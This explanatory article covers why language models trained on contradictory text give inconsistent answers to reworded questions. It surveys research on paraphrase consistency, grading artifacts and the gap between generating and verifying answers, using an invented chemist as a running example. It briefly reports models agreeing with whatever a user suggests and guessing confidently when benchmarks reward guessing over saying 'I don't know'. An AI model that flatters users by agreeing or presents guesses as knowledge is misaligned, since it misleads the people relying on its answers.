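# Conflicting facts in a language model's parameters and inconsistent answers across paraphrases

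## What it means for a model to store conflicting facts

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts how a piece of text will continue. Most of what it can tell a user about the world comes from its training text, such as web pages, books and encyclopaedia articles. Some of those texts contradict each other, and a model trained on them may give one answer to a question and an incompatible answer when the user rewords it. This is a reliability problem for engineers. It also makes it unclear what the model believes on the matter, or whether it believes anything at all.

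Ada Brandt, an invented chemist, earned only one doctorate. Of the 100 documents in a model's training text that say where she earned it, 60 say Uppsala University and 40 say Lund University. A user asks the trained model, "Where did Ada Brandt take her doctorate?" and it answers "Uppsala". The user then asks, "Which university gave Ada Brandt her PhD?" and it answers "Lund".

### How text becomes memory

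Given any stretch of text, a language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example in which "all" has a probability of 0.44 of following "So long and thanks for", "the" has a probability of 0.33, and less likely words share the rest. The model's parameters, most of which are called weights, are the numbers that determine how it calculates these probabilities. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

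In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. An algorithm then computes a penalty called the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Finally, the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

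When a training sentence says that Ada Brandt earned her doctorate at Uppsala, the update makes "Uppsala" a little more probable after the words that precede it, and usually after similar words too. A document that says Lund does the same for "Lund". Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one candidate's probability lowers the others'. The model stores all this in its parameters, not in a database with an entry for Brandt's university. What it can recall from the parameters alone, with no document in the prompt, is called its parametric memory.

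A little arithmetic shows where this tug of war would settle in an idealised case. Suppose all 100 documents lead up to the university's name with the same words. Treat each name as a single token, and let *p* be the probability of "Uppsala" and 1 − *p* that of "Lund". The average loss over the documents is

L(*p*) = −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest where 0.6/*p* = 0.4/(1 − *p*), that is, at *p* = 0.6. The training objective, left to itself, rewards frequency matching: each competing claim gets a probability equal to its share of the relevant texts.

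Frequency matching is a baseline from which models can depart. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer, which frequency alone does not explain. The paper also describes how a measurement can suggest this preference where none exists. If half the texts give the correct answer and the other half are split evenly among N different errors, a pure frequency matcher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error only 0.5/N. The correct answer is then more probable than any single error, even though the model has no preference for truth. In the Ada Brandt example, if the forty dissenting documents were split evenly among Lund, Oslo, Copenhagen and Helsinki, Uppsala would be favored over each of them by six to one, instead of over Lund by three to two.

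Real documents also use different words to lead into a fact, and this matters more. Training adjusts the probabilities of what follows the wordings in the documents. The model's answer to a question that no document contains depends on how it generalises, and the training objective does not guarantee that it will generalise to every rewording in the same way.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and added passages about things that do not exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars. In two versions of the experiment, the model was trained on each passage ten times, 100 steps apart. At every step they measured the probability the model gave to a target phrase in three kinds of test sentence: one copied from the passage,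 one that paraphrased it, and one that required combining several of its sentences. The probability jumped after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. This suggests that a model learns a fact through many small gains, each followed by partial forgetting.

The jump was largest for the copied sentence and smaller for the paraphrase, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers reworded the passage at each encounter. Verbatim repetition produced bigger jumps and faster forgetting. If that carries over to Ada Brandt, a model trained on sixty copies of one biography may learn a particular sentence, while a model trained on sixty independent accounts may learn the fact well enough to recall it when the wording changes.

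*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93, again in OLMo, between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability that the model recalls it correctly. This result doesn't show how the model divides probability between conflicting claims about the same fact. On a logarithmic scale, a claim that appears in 60 documents is also only slightly more frequent than a rival claim that appears in 40.

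### How a prompt yields an answer

A prompt is text for the model to continue. Questions work as prompts because answers are probable continuations of them. The training text contains many questions followed by answers, and developers add hundreds of thousands more in a later training stage. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* makes "Charles" a likely next token, and "Darwin" is then likely to follow "Charles". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

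Suppose that for the first question about Ada Brandt, the model gives "Uppsala" a probability of 0.55, "Lund" 0.35, and all other answers a combined 0.10. *Large Language Models*, a later chapter of the same textbook, describes the two basic ways to choose an answer from these probabilities. Random sampling draws an answer according to the probabilities, so the same question would produce "Lund" about 35 times in 100. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it should produce "Uppsala" every time.

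This is why the example needs greedy decoding. With sampling, a user could get two different answers even if the wording had no effect. With greedy decoding, a switch from "Uppsala" to "Lund" means that the ranking has changed. For example, the second wording might give "Uppsala" a probability of 0.40 and "Lund" 0.48. However, greedy decoding hides the size of the lead, so the output is the same whether the top two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01.

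Even greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt on a commercial service. Thinking Machines' engineering post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and with limited precision a different order can give a slightly different sum. That difference could change the model's answer when two candidates are nearly tied.

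The 0.55 is the probability the model gives to certain text coming next after a prompt, and it changes with the prompt's wording. It shouldn't be read as the model's credence, meaning its degree of confidence that Ada Brandt studied at Uppsala. Whether anything in the model should be called credence is a separate question.

### Texts, memory and behaviour

The research literature often conflates corpus conflict, intra-memory conflict and answer inconsistency. Corpus conflict occurs when two or more training documents make incompatible claims about the same matter. Intra-memory conflict occurs when a model's parameters encode both claims. Answer inconsistency occurs when a model gives incompatible answers to questions that mean the same thing, whatever the cause.

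Corpus conflict is common even in carefully edited text. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) count a fact as inconsistent if anything else in the same corpus contradicts it. They drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and used a search system to look for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3 percent. This is a lower bound, because the system can miss contradictions. In one example, a French nobleman born in 1492 received a title in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia says the title was created in the year of his birth. More than half of the contradictions in a larger collection they later built were numerical, and many of those were off by one.

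The open web is probably worse. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for a quarter of the unambiguous factual questions researchers tried. They also show how easily texts can appear to conflict when they don't. One text calls George Washington a president and another calls him a jazz trombonist, and both are right because they describe different men. The Ada Brandt example stipulates that there is one chemist and one doctorate, so at least forty documents are wrong.

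Conflicts in the training data, in the parameters and in the answers can each occur without the others. A model might be trained on the forty Lund documents early and later lose their claim, so that the corpus contains a conflict but the parameters don't. Another might store both claims but rank "Uppsala" first under every wording, so that greedy decoding never produces the second claim. A third might store nothing about Ada Brandt and produce a plausible Scandinavian university each time, with the choice depending on the phrasing. Its answers would look exactly like those of a model that switches between two stored claims.

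### One term, two definitions

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), gives the standard classification of knowledge conflicts, which has three categories. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model has stored in its parameters, as when a news article in the prompt names a new chief executive but the model has stored the old one. In an inter-context conflict, documents in the prompt contradict each other. The third category is intra-memory conflict, which the survey defines less clearly.

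The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* uses the term "intra-memory conflict" for both inconsistent answers and the state of the parameters that is supposed to explain them. It defines the conflict as a condition in which models "generate differing responses" to inputs that mean the same thing but differ in form. Consistent with that definition, it lists random sampling among the causes, because sampling can produce entirely different content from the same context. But it also describes conflicting knowledge that "coexists within the parameters" and names contradictory training text as the fundamental cause. Another cause it lists is knowledge editing, in which engineers alter a few parameters to change a fact and may leave the old version intact elsewhere, so a model can store conflicting facts even if its training text contains no contradiction.

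If intra-memory conflict is defined by its symptom, inconsistent answers, then switching from sampling to greedy decoding would remove some conflicts without changing any parameters. The claim that conflicting memories cause inconsistent answers would also become true by definition, when it should be a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

Most later work defines the term by what the model stores. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) use it for conflicting knowledge in a model's parameters, which they trace to training text in which a fact changes over time or depends on viewpoint. They expect such a fact to produce several competing answers that share the probability between them. They concede that a lack of information can flatten the probabilities as competing information does, so a wide spread of answers does not prove a conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between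 LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper that reviews this work, defines the conflict by its origin in contradictory training data, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes it as training knowledge that is internally inconsistent. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) most clearly relates stored conflict to inconsistent answers, placing the inconsistency within parametric knowledge and treating divergent answers as the way it shows up in output.

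Usage has not settled, though. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (October 2026) still defines intra-memory conflict by divergent answers to differently phrased queries. *ConflictBank* (2024) calls conflicts within the parameters "embedded" and those introduced by outside documents "retrieved". *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) uses the storage definition in its abstract and the behavioural one in its review of earlier work, and credits both to the same survey.

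Their experiment nonetheless suggests a definite meaning for "encoded". They wrote biographies of invented people. For a thousand of these people, they wrote two versions that differ in one detail, such as the university, and they trained one model on both versions and a twin on only one. For Ada Brandt, the twin would be a model that never saw the forty Lund documents. If the original model gives "Lund" clearly more probability than the twin does, the Lund documents have left a lasting trace in the original's parameters. That trace may not amount to a stored claim, let alone a belief.

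### The candidate verdicts

Suppose, then, that the model really does answer "Uppsala" to one wording and "Lund" to the other, and that both sets of documents have left their trace. There are five things one might conclude about its state of mind, if it has one:

- It believes that Ada Brandt studied at Uppsala, and "Lund" is a slip. (Or the reverse.)
- It believes both claims, and so has contradictory beliefs.
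- It suspends judgment. The question is one on which it has a settled neutral attitude, and the two answers are what comes out when a user presses for a name anyway.
- Its store is divided into fragments, bodies of information that are each coherent but guide its answers in different circumstances. One wording calls on the Uppsala fragment and the other on the Lund fragment.
- It has no belief on the matter. This differs from suspending judgment in the way that someone who has never heard of Ada Brandt differs from a biographer who has weighed the documents and remains undecided.

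Some of these accounts are compatible. A divided store might be one way of believing both claims, and a model with no belief about Ada Brandt could still have beliefs about other things.

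## Testing whether the answers depend on the wording

Before choosing between these verdicts, it is worth making sure that there is something to explain. The switch from "Uppsala" to "Lund" could come from random sampling, or the two questions might not quite match, if one asks where Ada Brandt studied and the other where she took her degree. The standard test deals with these possibilities in five steps:

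1. Write several rewordings of the question.
2. Check that each rewording asks for the same information as the original. The question and the rewordings that pass form a paraphrase set.
3. Fix the decoding, normally by making it greedy.
4. Put each wording to the model separately and grade the answers by their meaning.
5. Compute how often the answers agree.

This looks simple, but small choices in checking and grading can create inconsistency where there is none, or hide a good deal of it.

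### ParaRel and pairwise agreement

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a test that others have since extended and borrowed from, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. The models of the time, such as Google's BERT, filled in blanks instead of answering questions, so ParaRel consists of sentence patterns. For example, a model should give the same television network for "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". ParaRel has 328 patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born. Experts corrected the patterns and threw out any they could not agree on. Graduate students who judged a sample agreed with the researchers on 95.5 percent of the paraphrases.

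They measured consistency only on the 31 relations that have a single right answer, because a model that names Albania as a neighbour of Greece under one wording and Bulgaria under another has not contradicted itself. They also made the test easier by restricting the model's choices to the possible answers for each relation.

Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. A fact with *n* wordings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a model answers "Uppsala" to three of five wordings about Ada Brandt and "Lund" to the other two. Three of the ten pairs agree on Uppsala and one agrees on Lund, so consistency is 40 percent. If only one wording produced "Lund", consistency would still be just 60 percent, because that answer disagrees with the other four.

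The most consistent model, BERT-large, scored 61.1 percent on consistency. It got 48.1 percent of the facts right under the standard pattern, but only 29.5 percent right under every pattern.

Consistent answers are not evidence that a model is accurate or knows the facts. A dummy program that always named the most common answer for a relation scored 100 percent on consistency and 23.1 percent on accuracy. BERT-large showed a milder version of this. Its answers agreed in 48.1 percent of pairs even on facts it never got right under any pattern, compared with 65.2 percent on facts it got right at least once. A model can apparently default to the same wrong answer under many wordings.

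BERT is tiny by current standards. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) tested whether larger models are more consistent, using a cleaned version of ParaRel. The original dataset listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of one games console, so a model could give two different answers and have both counted as correct. Meta's LLaMA model scored 0.67 for consistency with 7 billion parameters and 0.71 with 65 billion, a small improvement for a ninefold increase in size.

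Retrieval helped more. Atlas, which retrieves Wikipedia passages before it answers, scored 0.74 with only 330 million parameters and 0.77 with 880 million. The smaller version scored 0.60 without retrieval, though it had not been adapted to work that way. Retrieval is useful for someone who wants a reliable product, but the model then no longer answers from its parameters alone, so anyone testing what the model itself has stored should turn off both retrieval and web search.

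### Steady averages, unsteady answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied the whole procedure to models that write free-form answers. They tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

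GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following a cue such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". A lexical filter then removed a paraphrase if it and the original shared at least 80 percent of the words in the shorter of the two. The remaining paraphrases had to pass two checks of meaning. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether both questions asked for exactly the same thing, and a separate model checked that each question entailed the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the benchmark.

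Decoding was deterministic. On the two factual benchmarks, a panel of four grader models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three agreed. The researchers used these labels to compute several measures, shown here for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Questions answered correctly in the benchmark's own wording | 38.3% |
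| Average accuracy | Correct answers, averaged over all wordings | 37.4% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Questions whose most common label across wordings is "correct" | 38.4% |
| Mismatch rate | Questions whose original label differs from the most common label | 13.9% |
| Non-determinism rate | Paraphrase sets with at least two different labels | 29.7% |
| Accuracy on at least one wording | Questions answered correctly at least once | 49.2% |
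| Accuracy on all wordings | Questions answered correctly every time | 25.0% |

("Non-determinism" is an unfortunate name, since the decoding is deterministic. It means disagreement between wordings.)

GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3 percent with the original wording and 38.4 percent with a majority vote across wordings, but for about one question in seven, the original wording got a different label from the one that most wordings got. Accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in the original wording. The majority vote overturned 11.3 percent of those, or about 45, but it also changed 7.2 percent of the other 642 or so to correct, or about 46, for a net gain of one question.

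In general, let *A* be the original accuracy, *l* the share of correct answers lost and *g* the share of failures rescued. The change in accuracy is

Δ*A* = (1 − *A*)*g* − *Al*,

which here is 0.617 × 0.072 − 0.383 × 0.113, or about 0.001. Accuracy subtracts the losses from the gains, while the mismatch rate adds them together. It also counts about 54 further questions on which GPT-4.1 moved between a wrong answer and no answer, which cannot affect accuracy at all.

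If the benchmark's wording is just one ordinary way of asking, a model should succeed on it and fail on the alternatives about as often as the reverse, so gains and losses from rewording should be roughly equal. A model that had memorised the benchmark would lose more than it gained, and Faghih and colleagues point out that changes in both directions are hard to explain by memorisation alone. *The Wording Effect* (2026), another study of reworded benchmarks, reports positive and negative changes separately so that they don't cancel out.

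Of the questions that GPT-4.1 got right at least once, it got only about half right every time (last two rows of the table).

Other models did worse. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1 percent on TruthfulQA, although the majority vote didn't change its accuracy. Qwen-3 0.6B had the highest non-determinism rate, 47.6 percent on GSM8K. Larger models and those that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent. GPT-4.1 was much more consistent at mathematics, with a mismatch rate of 3.1 percent on GSM8K. This makes sense, since a model can recalculate a sum however the question is worded, but it can't work out a fact such as where Ada Brandt took her doctorate.

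The 29.7 percent figure for GPT-4.1 is inconsistent with a breakdown in the same paper, which gives the model a non-determinism rate of 33.9 percent on the SimpleQA questions it originally got right and 42.1 percent on the rest. Together, those rates imply an overall rate of about 39 percent. The conclusion holds either way, but the exact figure shouldn't be given much weight.

### When the paraphrase changes the question

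A careless paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can make a stable model look inconsistent. For example, a model asked "Where did Ada Brandt take her doctorate?" and "Where did Ada Brandt do her doctoral research?" may correctly name two different institutions.

Even a low rate of bad paraphrases matters, because one is enough to spoil a set. For SimpleQA, human judges disagreed with the automatic checks on about 3 percent of pairs. If 3 percent of the accepted paraphrases had changed the question's meaning, independently of one another, and each question had eight paraphrases, about 22 percent of the sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase. Not every bad paraphrase changes the label, but this figure is uncomfortably close to the non-determinism rate. The mismatch rate is safer, since one bad paraphrase will rarely change the most common label.

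Faghih and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the paraphrase filter. On GSM8K, where human agreement was lowest, they repeated the analysis with only the paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent, so as much as a third of its apparent instability on that benchmark may have come from faulty paraphrases. The stricter filter made little difference for weaker models, and GPT-3.5's rate stayed between 12 and 13 percent.

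Using a different generator can produce much worse paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several generators on TruthfulQA questions. Qwen2.5-3B preserved the meaning in only 65 percent of its paraphrases. Qwen3-8B preserved it in 99 percent, but largely by producing near-copies, which barely test whether answers depend on the wording. DeepSeek-V3 preserved it in 96 percent while varying the wording widely.

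They trained their own generator, by contrast, to find faithful paraphrases that make a model fail. They started with questions the model had answered correctly and counted a failure only if a judge confirmed that the paraphrase kept the question's meaning. On SimpleQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 fail 9.9 percent of the time, and at least one of five did so 26.0 percent of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 34.8 and 71.1 percent. Because the generator deliberately searches for weak spots, these rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's rewording would change the answer. They also exclude cases where a paraphrase corrects a wrong answer, since the model had answered every original question correctly.

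Bad paraphrases can go unnoticed even after a lot of checking. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report withdrawing an earlier version of their test. One of its wordings had reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so models that gave the same verdict twice appeared to contradict themselves.

A paraphrase can also keep the original meaning but be unnatural English. ParaRel contains patterns that produce sentences like "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and Hagström and colleagues found that such phrasing affected all the models they tested. This effect is a form of sensitivity to wording, but it is weak evidence about what a model believes.

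### Crude labels and lucky answers

Grading can also make answers look inconsistent, most simply by requiring them to take an exact form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format. When they graded by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma-2 scored from 25 to 90 percent on one multiple-choice benchmark, depending on the template. When a grader model judged the answers by meaning instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the evaluation rather than the models.

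The numbers behind this finding are close to those of Faghih and colleagues, even though the two conclusions sound opposite. Hua and colleagues had human graders check GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 88 percent of the questions and varied for the other 12 percent. In the data of Faghih and colleagues, the same model was right under some wordings and wrong under others on 14.1 percent of SimpleQA questions. The match is partly luck, since one team varied the instructions and the other varied the questions, but the two teams disagree mostly about whether 12 to 14 percent is a lot. GPT-4.1-mini fails most SimpleQA questions under any wording, so much of its stability comes from being wrong every time. Of the questions it got right at least once, it got only 37 percent right every time.

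Graders are usually language models too, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that rewording a grader's instructions can change its verdicts. At a minimum, the grading prompt has to stay the same across a paraphrase set.

Labeling answers only as "correct" or "incorrect" can hide inconsistency. If Ada Brandt studied at Uppsala and a model answers "Lund" to one wording and "Oslo" to another, both answers are labeled incorrect and the model looks consistent. On MATH-500, two random wordings had a 0.13 chance of giving GPT-3.5's answers different labels, but a 0.35 chance of producing different numbers. Comparing only labels is therefore a serious problem when looking for conflicting memories, because it misses cases where a model stores two different false claims about the same matter.

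Abstentions, by contrast, inflate the count. "Lund" and "I don't know" get different labels, but they don't contradict each other. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o had a mismatch rate of 19.1 percent, and judging by its flip rates, about half of those mismatches were switches between a wrong answer and no answer. In those cases the wording affected whether the model answered, but the model didn't give conflicting answers.

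A model can also answer a wording correctly by luck. Faghih and colleagues treat one correct answer in a set as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge somewhere, because a random guess at the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from. But guesses are rarely that random. A model that stores nothing about Ada Brandt may still name a plausible Scandinavian university each time. If it picked from five, independently and with equal chances, it would name the right one at least once in nine wordings 87 percent of the time. Adding paraphrases can only raise accuracy on at least one wording and lower accuracy on all wordings, so neither measure is comparable between studies with paraphrase sets of different sizes.

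A model may still encode a fact that it fails to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts it tested, yet fail to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly. When the models could think before answering, the failures dropped to 11 or 12 percent. One wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the fact. But showing that it has the fact takes more than one correct answer out of nine. The answer should recur under new wordings, or at least come up more often than the plausible alternatives.

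### Noise, and models released in 2026

The newest models in Faghih and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from 2025. Testing newer models is harder in one respect, because testers can't always control the decoding. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o4-mini does not let users set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Even at a low temperature, some models' answers vary a good deal. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes an experiment that sent identical prompts ten times at a temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.97 on one survey item and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60. If GPT-5.4-mini gave a new answer to a reworded prompt, a tester could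 easily mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

Repeating a question in the same wording shows how much a model's answers vary without any rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked 25 models whether each of 250 statements was true, using two wordings of the instruction and repeating each wording once. The difference between agreement across repeats and agreement across wordings measures the effect of the rewording itself.

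| Model | Same verdict when reworded | Same verdict when repeated | Cost of rewording, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.6% | 99.2% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0% | 99.0% | 3.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.8% | 99.2% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.4% | 99.8% | 11.4 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why the repeats matter. It changed its verdict on 9.6 percent of the statements when the wording changed, which looks almost as bad as Llama 3 8B, a much older model. But it changed its verdict on 7.8 percent when nothing changed at all, and the remaining difference is too small to distinguish from zero. (A very noisy model can also hide a real effect of wording, since it has little agreement left to lose. The researchers decline to interpret results where agreement across repeats is below 90 percent.)

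So the effect persists in recent models, but it is small on this task. The task is also an easy test of consistency, because only the wording of the instruction changes (for example, from "factually correct" to "accurate"), the statement stays the same, and there are only two possible answers.

Other tests of recent models suggest the same, but not conclusively. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4 answered both versions of a logic question correctly 98.7 percent of the time when the rewording changed active voice to passive, and 91.7 percent of the time when it rewrote a quantifier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) finds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same moral verdict after rewording on at least nine of ten scenarios, but ten is a very small sample.

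*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested the models on 15 questions about bird flu, each worded six ways and asked 30 times per wording. It found both models highly consistent, though phrasing still made a difference. It measured the similarity of whole answers with sentence embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. This method is reasonable for health advice, but it would probably rate two biographies of Ada Brandt as nearly identical if they differed only in the name of the university.

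The large instability figures for obscure facts therefore come from models released in 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 the most recent. They may not apply to the newest models. Tests that use yes-or-no verdicts and logic puzzles don't show whether those models give stable answers about a fact like Ada Brandt's university.

### Short answers and long ones

Rewording a question is one way to change the elicitation condition, the circumstance in which a model has to produce a piece of information. Another is to ask for a biography of Ada Brandt, which might mention the university in passing.

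Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, wrote five factual questions on each of 600 topics from Wikipedia. They asked each question alone, and then all five together in one request. They tested 16 small open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using greedy decoding.

Between 73 and 78 percent of the answers were "aligned", meaning that the short and long answers were both correct or both incorrect, with little difference between models. This measure overstates consistency because two different wrong dates count as agreement, and every model was wrong in both formats more often than it was right in both. Some alignment would also occur by chance. If a model were right 45 percent of the time in short answers and 40 percent in long ones, with no connection between them, 51 percent of its answers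 would still align.

When the two formats disagreed, the short answer was usually correct. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3 percent for the first fact requested to 30.1 percent for the fifth. After four correct facts in a row, the chance that the next would be correct was 57 percent, compared with a baseline of 30 percent. Part of this increase is probably because some topics are better known than others, as the researchers deliberately mixed popular and obscure pages. But the drop in accuracy between the first and fifth facts suggests that a model can fail to produce a fact because of what else it has to produce at the same time, which a test made up entirely of short questions would miss.

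### Producing a fact and recognising it

A user can also supply the answer and ask the model to check it, for example with "Did Ada Brandt take her doctorate at Lund?" *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts from a simple definition in which a model is consistent if it labels the answer it has just generated as correct. This definition is weak because a model that labels every answer as correct would get a perfect score.

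Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured how often a model produces the right answer, accepts the right answer, and rejects a wrong one. They call the difference between producing and checking answers the generation-verification gap. To see where the gap comes from, they trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the earlier ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly and then levelled off.

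Commercial models released in 2026 also have this gap. GPT-5.4 gives the correct final score of a basketball game from around 2013 about half the time, but when it is shown a score, it accepts a correct one 80 percent of the time and rejects a wrong one 88 percent of the time. Suppose two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to check their answer. If the two checks are independent, the model will confirm only the correct score in about 70 percent of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong score in 2.4 percent, and both in about 10 percent. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

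A further stage of the training experiment matters most for conflicting memories. Once a model had learned an invented fact, Davidson and colleagues replaced the old answer with a new one in all the training sentences and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check either answer, they accepted both. So a model could pass the paraphrase test by answering "Uppsala" to every open question about Ada Brandt, and still say yes when asked whether she took her doctorate at Lund.

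That "yes" needs a control, because models tend to agree with whatever a user suggests. Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, where the song at a given rank changes from week to week. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a certain song had held a certain rank in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting songs that had held the rank in an adjacent week than other songs picked at random from the top ten, and the difference faded as the weeks got further apart. A general tendency to agree would not produce that pattern. For Ada Brandt, the equivalent control is to ask about a university that no document connects with her, such as Copenhagen. If the model accepts Copenhagen as readily as Lund, its "yes" to Lund is not evidence of what it has stored.

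## Tracing inconsistent answers to contradictory training text

Suppose that under greedy decoding, with a properly checked paraphrase set, the model still answers "Uppsala" to one wording and "Lund" to another. The forty documents that contradict the rest are the obvious candidate for the cause, but the switch alone doesn't prove it. A model can switch answers without any contradiction in its training text, and it doesn't always switch when there is one.

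### How close the contest has to be

A frequency-matching model gives Uppsala a probability of 0.6 and Lund 0.4, so greedy decoding produces "Uppsala" every time unless the wording itself moves the balance. Log-odds are a convenient unit for such movements. If *p* is the probability of Uppsala and Lund has the rest, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is positive when Uppsala leads, negative when Lund leads and zero when they are tied. Suppose each wording *w* adds its own shift *s* to the balance in the documents:

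log-odds under *w* = ln(Uppsala documents / Lund documents) + *s*(*w*).

With 60 documents for Uppsala and 40 for Lund, the log-odds of Uppsala start at ln 1.5, or 0.41. A wording that shifts them by 0.5 towards Lund brings them to −0.09, which gives Lund a probability of 0.52, and the answer flips. With 95 documents against 5, the log-odds start at 2.94. The same shift leaves them at 2.44, a probability of 0.92 for Uppsala, and the user doesn't see the conflict.

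The 0.5 is only illustrative, but it is smaller than the shift of 0.63 in the earlier example, where Uppsala fell from 0.55 to 0.40 and Lund rose from 0.35 to 0.48. A shift of 0.5 can overturn a majority of at most about 62 to 38, so conflicting text in the corpus isn't enough by itself to make answers inconsistent. If one Wikipedia table gives a wrong date and hundreds of pages give the right one, ordinary rewording of the question shouldn't produce the wrong date.

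### Switching without a contradiction

Inconsistent answers don't require a conflict in the corpus either. A model that has learned nothing about Ada Brandt might give each of five Scandinavian universities a probability of 0.2. The log-odds between any two of them are zero, so the slightest effect of wording decides the answer. Such a model can therefore switch answers more often than one with a sixty-forty conflict.

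In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They repeated one prompt instead of rewording it, but a model whose answers vary this much could also answer differently when the question is reworded. They also prove that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if the training text contains no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect the error rate after pretraining to be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Developers often use later training to reduce such errors, but Kalai and his colleagues argue that the errors persist because most benchmarks give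 no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

A model is most likely to lack a fact when the subject is obscure and the model is small. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Across 16 models from four families, the number of parameters and the topic's frequency in the training data together explained 60 percent of the variation in how well models recalled references. Within single families, they explained 74 to 94 percent.

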